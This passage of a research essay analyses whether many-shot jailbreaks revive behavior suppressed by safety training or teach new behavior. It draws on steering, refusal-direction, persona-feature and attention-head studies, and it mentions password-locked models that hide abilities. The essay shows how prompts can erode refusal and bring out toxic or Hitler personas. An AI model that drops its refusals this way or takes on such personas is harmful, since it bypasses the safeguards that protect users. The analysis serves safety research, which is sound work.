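A better experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data contained the behavior. The researchers would give both the same safety training and then plot how the behavior grows with the number of shots, as Anil and colleagues did for Claude 2.0. They should also plot these curves for the two base models. Otherwise, they could not tell whether safety training had erased the behavior or whether its presence in the pretraining data had never made a difference.

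The table gives four possible results. Each number is how many shots a model needs before it misbehaves half the time. The numbers are made up, and only the pattern matters.

| Before safety training, exposed model / filtered model | After safety training, exposed model / filtered model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 20 | 50 / 200 | The prompt can teach the behavior, but earlier learning survived and makes it much easier |
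| 5 / 20 | 200 / 200 | Safety training erased the advantage of earlier learning, and the prompt teaches the behavior again |
| 5 / 5 | 50 / 50 | The prompt is enough, and earlier learning of this behavior never mattered |
| 5 / never | 50 / never | The prompt cannot teach the behavior, so the attack depends on revival |

The first result seems the most likely to me for something like insults. It would also be the hardest to reduce to a single answer, because the size of the gap would matter more than whether there is one. A fourfold difference would mean that revival and new learning both contribute, and the balance between them might change with the behavior and the size of the model.

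Several factors could distort the comparison. If the filtered model responds less well to safety training, it might need fewer shots for that reason alone. Researchers could correct for this by continuing safety training until both models are equally unlikely to misbehave without examples. They would also have to keep the behavior out of the fine-tuning data. *No Safe Dose* found that fine-tuning after pretraining can reduce the benefit of filtering, and that one filtered model's rate of unsafe images rose by 9.4 percentage points. Prompts of the same length with harmless examples would show how much of the effect came from weakened refusal. Each condition also needs more than one training run, since two models can differ by chance.

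The existing models aren't quite suitable. The main *Deep Ignorance* models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which would hold only about six of the long examples that Anil and colleagues used for policy-breaking requests, though more yes-or-no personality questions would fit. Training new models need not take as much computing as *Deep Ignorance* did. Each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models took five days on 128 high-end chips (about 15,600 chip-hours), but Li and colleagues trained each of theirs in under 12 hours on 16. They also trained two copies at every level of toxic text. Someone could give all of these models the same politeness training and measure how many insults in a prompt it takes to undo it.

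Planting a behavior would give a cleaner test than filtering one out. Researchers could invent a habit that no real document contains, such as answering every question by complaining about a fictional neighbor, and add a few thousand examples of it to one model's pretraining data but not another's. They would then know for certain that the second model had never learned it. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they gave one copy of Qwen1.5 extra harmful training before safety training. Researchers could quickly test those two copies with many-shot prompts instead of fine-tuning, but both copies learned from the same pretraining text, so the test would only measure the effect of the extra training.

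Two 2026 studies cover parts of this design. Dai and Patel compared stages of training in one model but had no filtered version of it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when in pretraining models first received data designed to make them safer. In ordinary use, the models benefited from receiving this data at the very beginning or a fifth of the way through. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems and then measured how often attacks succeeded. Neither study compares many-shot curves between models that learned the behavior in pretraining and models that did not.

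### From possible to actual

Even conclusive evidence of revival in a small model would not show that revival explains the attacks on Claude 2.0 or Llama. If Xie and colleagues' result applies to the artificial-language networks, those networks could recover the suppressed sources only through revival. Larger models can also learn arbitrary labels and simple new rules from a prompt, so they could produce the same behavior without revival.

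The way researchers hide a behavior may also make it unusually easy to revive. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password-locked model can hide an ability using one simple rule, while in a real model the hiding may depend on context in much more complicated ways. They had also trained their models to be good at the hidden tasks, so the ability may have been easier to bring out than one picked up from scattered web pages. Both differences would make revival look easier than it is in a released model.

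A small model's failure to recover its old behavior also wouldn't show that released models have lost theirs. Arora and colleagues suppressed behavior by fine-tuning on a single source, which is a crude method. Li and colleagues' results suggest that safety training that teaches a model to recognize harmful requests might leave more of the old behavior intact, because the model has to keep the concept in order to refuse.

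Released models also increasingly have a mixed training history. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data. They then trained a separate version for safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. They plan to extend the filtering to individual kinds of harm. A model like this might refuse two requests in the same words, one about a subject it learned thoroughly in pretraining and the other about a subject the filter had mostly removed. If a many-shot prompt got it to answer both, the prompt could be reviving suppressed behavior in the first case and teaching new behavior in the second.

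Outsiders usually can't tell which case they are looking at. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) surveyed statements by several leading developers who said they filtered harmful content from their pretraining data. It found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter had worked.

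## Evidence from inside the model

Outsiders may never learn what a developer trained a model on, but if the developer has released the weights, they can examine the network while it processes a many-shot prompt. If the prompt revives suppressed behavior, the network should enter a state it could already reach before safety training. If the prompt teaches new behavior, a change should build up through circuits that read the examples. Researchers have mostly studied harmless tasks so far, and they have usually found a mixture, in which the prompt creates a new link between concepts the model already had.

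### Representations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer adjusts. The activations represent the token in its context, so the word "bank" has different activations in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

Researchers can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to a concept. To find a direction for rudeness, they record the activations for rude and polite texts, average each set, and subtract the polite average from the rude one. If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for rude texts and (1, 3) for polite ones, the difference would be (3, 0). A text with a high first number would then probably be rude.

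The direction might instead reflect something that accompanies rudeness, such as short sentences. To check this, researchers can add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, and see whether its answers change. Dai and Patel cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who showed that refusal depends on a direction of this kind and that removing it suppresses refusals. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), later work found several independent refusal directions.

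A direction that passes the steering test may still show only that the model has a concept, such as rudeness, which even a polite model needs. To make a good case for revival, researchers would have to find the direction in the base model, show that the examples move the instruct model along it, and show that blocking this movement makes the attack fail. Even then, a skeptic could reply that the model learned from the prompt to apply a concept it already had to the assistant's replies.

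### Unfamiliar speaker labels

Something like this happened in the "banana" and "orange" experiment of Anil and colleagues. They computed the average difference between the activations at the user's label and at the assistant's across 1,000 ordinary conversations. This gave them a direction that distinguishes the two speakers. In 100 other conversations, they measured how closely the activations at each substitute word aligned with that direction.

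The alignment at the substitute words grew until each word pointed toward the correct speaker, while the alignment at the real labels hardly changed. When the assistant spoke first, the substitutes initially pointed toward the wrong speakers and then switched, presumably because the model initially treated the first speaker as the user.

So the model learned from the prompt which word stood for which speaker, but it already had the direction that separates users from assistants. A many-shot jailbreak could work the same way. The model would already have the concepts "assistant" and "rude", and would learn from 256 insults only that the assistant in this transcript is rude.

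To test this on jailbreaking, researchers could fill the conversations with insults and measure activation along a rudeness direction, taken from the base model, at the word that marks the assistant's turn. If that activation rose steadily while activations for other traits stayed the same, it would suggest that the model is tracking how this speaker behaves, which favors new learning. If activations also rose for traits absent from the examples, such as dishonesty or contempt for the law, it would be more plausible that the prompt had brought back a whole character.

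### Drift away from refusal

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* comes closer to observing the attack itself. The researchers placed different numbers of harmful examples before a harmful request and recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. They compared these activations along two axes, the ones along which activations varied most when the models were given harmful and harmless requests without examples. With one example, the request's activations were among those of the harmful requests. They moved further toward the harmless side with two, four and eight examples, and were fully on that side with sixteen.

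The map does not show whether the model had stopped treating the request as harmful or had only stopped preparing to refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* describes work from 2025 that separates the two. In that work, signs of harmfulness appeared at the tokens of the request and signs of refusal at the tokens after it, and some jailbreaks weakened refusal without reversing the judgment of harm. The many-shot study measured at the final token, where refusal would be expected to appear, so the drift is probably at least partly a loss of refusal, which all three explanations predict.

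Crossing to the harmless side also may not be enough to get an answer. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary instruction rarely gave harmful answers even after 128 harmful examples, though the examples may have been weaker.

A simple control would draw the same map using harmless examples or essays of equal length. If these harmless texts moved the request just as far, weakened refusal would explain the drift. Testing insults would require a different map, because a question about opera starts on the harmless side.

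The researchers instead interpret the drift as a temporary form of malicious fine-tuning, which would be new learning. Their argument begins with some algebra. Part of each layer multiplies its input A by a grid of weights W. Suppose that an example in the prompt changes the input from A to A + D, so that the output is W(A + D). Now let r be a row of numbers chosen so that r times A equals 1. Then

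(W + WDr) × A = WA + WD = W(A + D)

The layer responds as if the example were absent and its weights had changed slightly, from W to W + WDr.

This is correct, but any example "changes the weights" in this sense, even a recipe or a paragraph about trains. Calling the change malicious fine-tuning requires showing that it points in the same direction as the change from real training on the harmful examples. The paper assumes this when it writes the activations after a many-shot prompt as the activations after a small training step on the same examples.

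A more direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the sixteen examples and compare the size and direction of the change in its activations with the change those examples cause in the prompt. A close match would support the comparison with fine-tuning but wouldn't rule out revival, because fine-tuning can also bring back stored abilities, as it did in the password-locked models.

### What fine-tuning collapses and examples restore

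*Representational de-collapse* studies the conflict between fine-tuning and prompting more directly, using a simple task in which examples in the prompt gradually overwrite something a model learned through supervised fine-tuning. The overwriting was stronger in larger models. Fine-tuning had collapsed the representations along the task's labels, meaning that inputs with the same label became much more alike inside the network. The examples reversed this and restored richer representations, similar to those the model had before fine-tuning.

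This result fits the revival explanation. Safety training might lead the model to group requests into roughly two categories, those to answer and those to refuse, and a many-shot prompt might restore the earlier, more detailed distinctions. At a minimum, the result suggests that fine-tuning had not destroyed the model's ability to tell the inputs apart.

But in-context learning may generally produce rich representations, even when there is no suppressed behavior to revive. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught Llama3-8B to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud". If each pair is plotted as a point on a grid, a straight line separates the classes. They gave the model the same examples, up to 200 per class, either in a prompt or as training data.

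Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt led to similar accuracy but very different activations inside the network. After fine-tuning, activations in the middle layers clustered in two opposite directions, one for each class, while with examples in the prompt they stayed varied in every layer. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast. The model could hardly have known about "Baz" and "Rud" beforehand, so varied activations alone don't show that an old behavior has come back.

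The contrast is also some evidence against the view that a many-shot prompt is a kind of fine-tuning. If prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples produce the same accuracy through different internal states, they are probably not equivalent, at least in this task.

The new rule still showed traces of pretraining. When Confavreux and colleagues put the examples in the prompt, the model favored the rule "which number is larger?", even when the true dividing line ran at another angle. This bias was still detectable after 200 examples per class. When the examples strictly alternated between the two classes, the model gave every new pair the same label, apparently because it was continuing the alternation and ignoring the numbers. Learning from a prompt seems to start with whatever pattern pretraining has made easiest.

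The de-collapse result would favor revival only if the restored state resembled the model's state before fine-tuning more than it resembled the state produced by learning an unrelated new rule. With a real jailbreak, researchers could compare the internal state of an instruct model that has processed 256 insults with that of its base model while it writes dialogue for a rude character. They would also need to test a model that never learned the behavior, because if its internal state looked the same after the insults, the resemblance would be weak evidence of revival.

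### Adding steering to examples

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, combines many-shot prompts with steering. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Five sets of questions covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two nihilistic outlooks. In each set, "yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model couldn't match the persona by repeating one word.

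The researchers gave the model up to 128 examples and steered it toward or away from each persona at different strengths. They predicted its answers with this formula:

log odds of the persona = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of shots. The number b sets the log odds with no steering and no examples, a sets how much steering matters, and γ sets how much the examples matter. When α is between 0 and 1, the exponent makes each additional example matter less than the one before. If α is zero and there is no steering, the formula gives the same odds as the two-task Bayesian law.

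For example, let a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the odds of the persona start at about 1 to 400 and become even at 36 shots, when √N = 6. Steering toward the persona with a strength of 1 adds 2 to the log odds, so the odds become even at 16 shots. Steering away from it with the same strength raises the number of shots needed to 64.

On data left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Its predicted tipping points, meaning the number of shots at which the persona becomes more likely than not, had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones. The left-out data came from other steering strengths, so these results show that the formula interpolates accurately between steering strengths, but not that it could predict a new behavior or a much longer prompt.

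Bigelow and colleagues interpret b as reflecting the prior and argue that steering changes the prior while examples supply evidence. On this reading, a persona that safety training has made unlikely is still available, and either steering or examples can bring it back.

However, the formula also fitted a task with no persona in it. The model had to label financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative, with the three labels switched around. It is very unlikely that pretraining gave the model a ready-made habit of using the labels in that particular wrong way. So b need not measure the strength of a suppressed behavior. It may only record where a curve starts, and a model that learned the behavior entirely from the prompt would have a starting point too. **A good fit to this formula therefore doesn't show revival.**

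Some of the steering results don't fit the theory neatly either. If examples push the model along the same direction as steering, activations recorded after several examples should give a steering direction at least as good as the one from activations recorded after a single question. Bigelow and colleagues found that the direction from several examples was weaker, even after they scaled both directions to the same length. Steering also worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some other models, including Phi-4-mini.

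Revival would be supported if the persona direction came from the base model and blocking it stopped the examples from working. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reported that directions from a base model can steer its fine-tuned versions, so this test looks feasible. The switched labels would make a good control, because the base model should have no direction for them.

### A character the prompt never names

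Berczi, Kim and colleagues found in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* that the same formula fits a case where the stored character is much easier to identify. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers containing harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border, none of which identified him by itself. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38 questions.

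Facts about someone's birthplace and musical taste contain no harmful behavior to copy, so the model must have supplied the rest of the character from its weights. This is good evidence that examples can select a stored character, along with traits that were not in the prompt. It is weaker evidence that safety training had left a suppressed tendency in place, because the model may have been playing a role. In some answers, it seemed aware that it was imitating someone.

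The same experiments also included the bird names mentioned earlier. Fine-tuning on those names had given a model a nineteenth-century persona, but putting up to 90 examples in a prompt produced essentially no change of persona. Lists of German cities and Israeli dishes also failed. Berczi and colleagues infer that a prompt can only bring out characters that are coherent and well represented in the pretraining data. That may be right, although many-shot attacks have used far more than 90 examples. If the inference holds, a model's weights can contain associations that fine-tuning can bring out but a prompt cannot easily bring out.

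Another test mixed the facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary answers from an AI assistant and put tags around the facts. The model then answered as Hitler when a question had the tags and mostly stayed a normal assistant when it didn't. Putting the tags on the assistant's answers instead reversed the effect. The link between the tags and the character must have come from the prompt, while the character came from pretraining, so the result is partly new learning and partly revival.

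They also tried to undo a persona with examples. After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the facts, they filled the prompt with normal assistant answers. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the fine-tuning had made two passes through the training data, but only 14% when it had made five. Prompts evidently have less effect on a trained behavior the longer the training lasted, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that light fine-tuning is easier to reverse than heavy fine-tuning.

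All of this evidence is behavioral. Berczi and colleagues planned to look next for a Hitler direction in the model's activations. If the facts moved the model along a direction that also exists in the base model, and removing that direction restored the normal answers, there would be much stronger evidence that the behavior comes from a stored character.

### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

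Another approach is to find the parts of the network responsible for task recognition and task learning, then test which of them a jailbreak needs. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) did the first half of this for ordinary classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of movie reviews. They scored every attention head in Llama3-8B and several other models for both task recognition and task learning. A recognition head pushes the model toward the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", while a learning head pushes it toward the correct label in that set.

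They then disabled the top 3% of each kind of head in turn, using prompts with eight examples. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, most answers were still valid labels, but accuracy dropped by about 30%. When the researchers scrambled the letters in the example texts, which left no rule to learn, disabling the learning heads made almost no difference.

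The distinction between recognition heads and learning heads doesn't match the one between revival and new learning. In ordinary sentiment prompts, a learning head may be using what the model already knows about the word "dreadful". Disabling the same kind of head also hurt accuracy when the labels were arbitrary. A model that revived a stored psychopath persona would still have to choose between "yes" and "no" for each statement, and under these definitions that choice would count as learning.

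The results also complicate the test of disabling induction heads, the model's copying circuits, to see whether the attack stops. Yang and colleagues found that induction heads overlap much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, and that disabling induction heads mainly makes the model lose track of what kind of answer it should give. If disabling them stopped a many-shot jailbreak, the model might no longer have recognized the situation, which would be consistent with revival.

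Nobody seems to have run this analysis on harmful examples. Dai and Patel say that work on the internal mechanisms of in-context learning usually studies generic tasks, personas or direct intervention in the network. The closest study they describe, by Halawi and colleagues (2024), found that false or harmful examples take effect late in the network's processing, and linked this to "false induction heads" that copy misleading context. Copying would ordinarily suggest new learning, but the overlap with recognition makes this evidence inconclusive.

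Which heads matter may also depend on the length of the answer. Yang and colleagues added the heads' outputs to a prompt that had no examples. For classification, the outputs of the recognition heads restored most of the benefit of examples. For writing short movie reviews with a given sentiment, the outputs of the learning heads worked better.

A better test would start with an invented habit, such as naming a vegetable at the end of every reply. Researchers would find the attention heads that a model needs to pick up this habit from a prompt, disable them, and check that the model could still recognize familiar tasks. Then they would give it a prompt containing 256 insults. If the model still became rude, it would have done so without the heads it needs to learn a new habit, and revival would look much more likely. If it stayed polite, that would give some support to new learning, though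 revival and new learning might depend on some of the same heads.

### Persona features

The best internal evidence for stored bad characters comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which compares GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and got 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after the harmful fine-tuning, then used steering to find the ten that most strongly controlled misbehavior.

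One of the ten features, which the researchers call the toxic persona, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. When they steered the original GPT-4o toward it, the model gave malicious answers in the style of a cartoon villain. Steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misbehavior. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

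This fits the idea that pretraining supplies characters and later influences can strengthen them, but the influence here was fine-tuning. The researchers report that jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona also strongly activate the toxic persona feature. But those prompts explicitly ask for a character, and a feature that represents toxic characters ought to respond to a description of one. A few hundred examples of an assistant giving harmful instructions might not have the same effect.

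The method is also more likely to find old concepts than new ones. The researchers built their list of features from pretraining text, then checked which features had become more active after fine-tuning. An entirely new concept created by fine-tuning would not have been on the list and could have appeared only as a combination of existing features. The steering results show that the toxic persona matters, but they can't rule out that something new was also involved.

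Still, this is probably the most useful tool available for studying many-shot jailbreaking, partly because it is so sensitive. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, although the model still scored zero on the misbehavior test. The same measurement might show how the first five or ten shots affect a model before its answers change.

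Researchers could track the feature as the number of insults or harmful answers in the prompt grows, then repeat the attack while holding the feature at its normal level. If the attack failed, and the feature had the same effect in the base model, that would be the first direct evidence of revival during a many-shot prompt. If the model became just as rude anyway, something else would have to be causing the rudeness, perhaps learning from the examples. If the feature hardly changed while the activity linked to refusal fell, weakened refusal would be the better explanation, at least for harmful requests.
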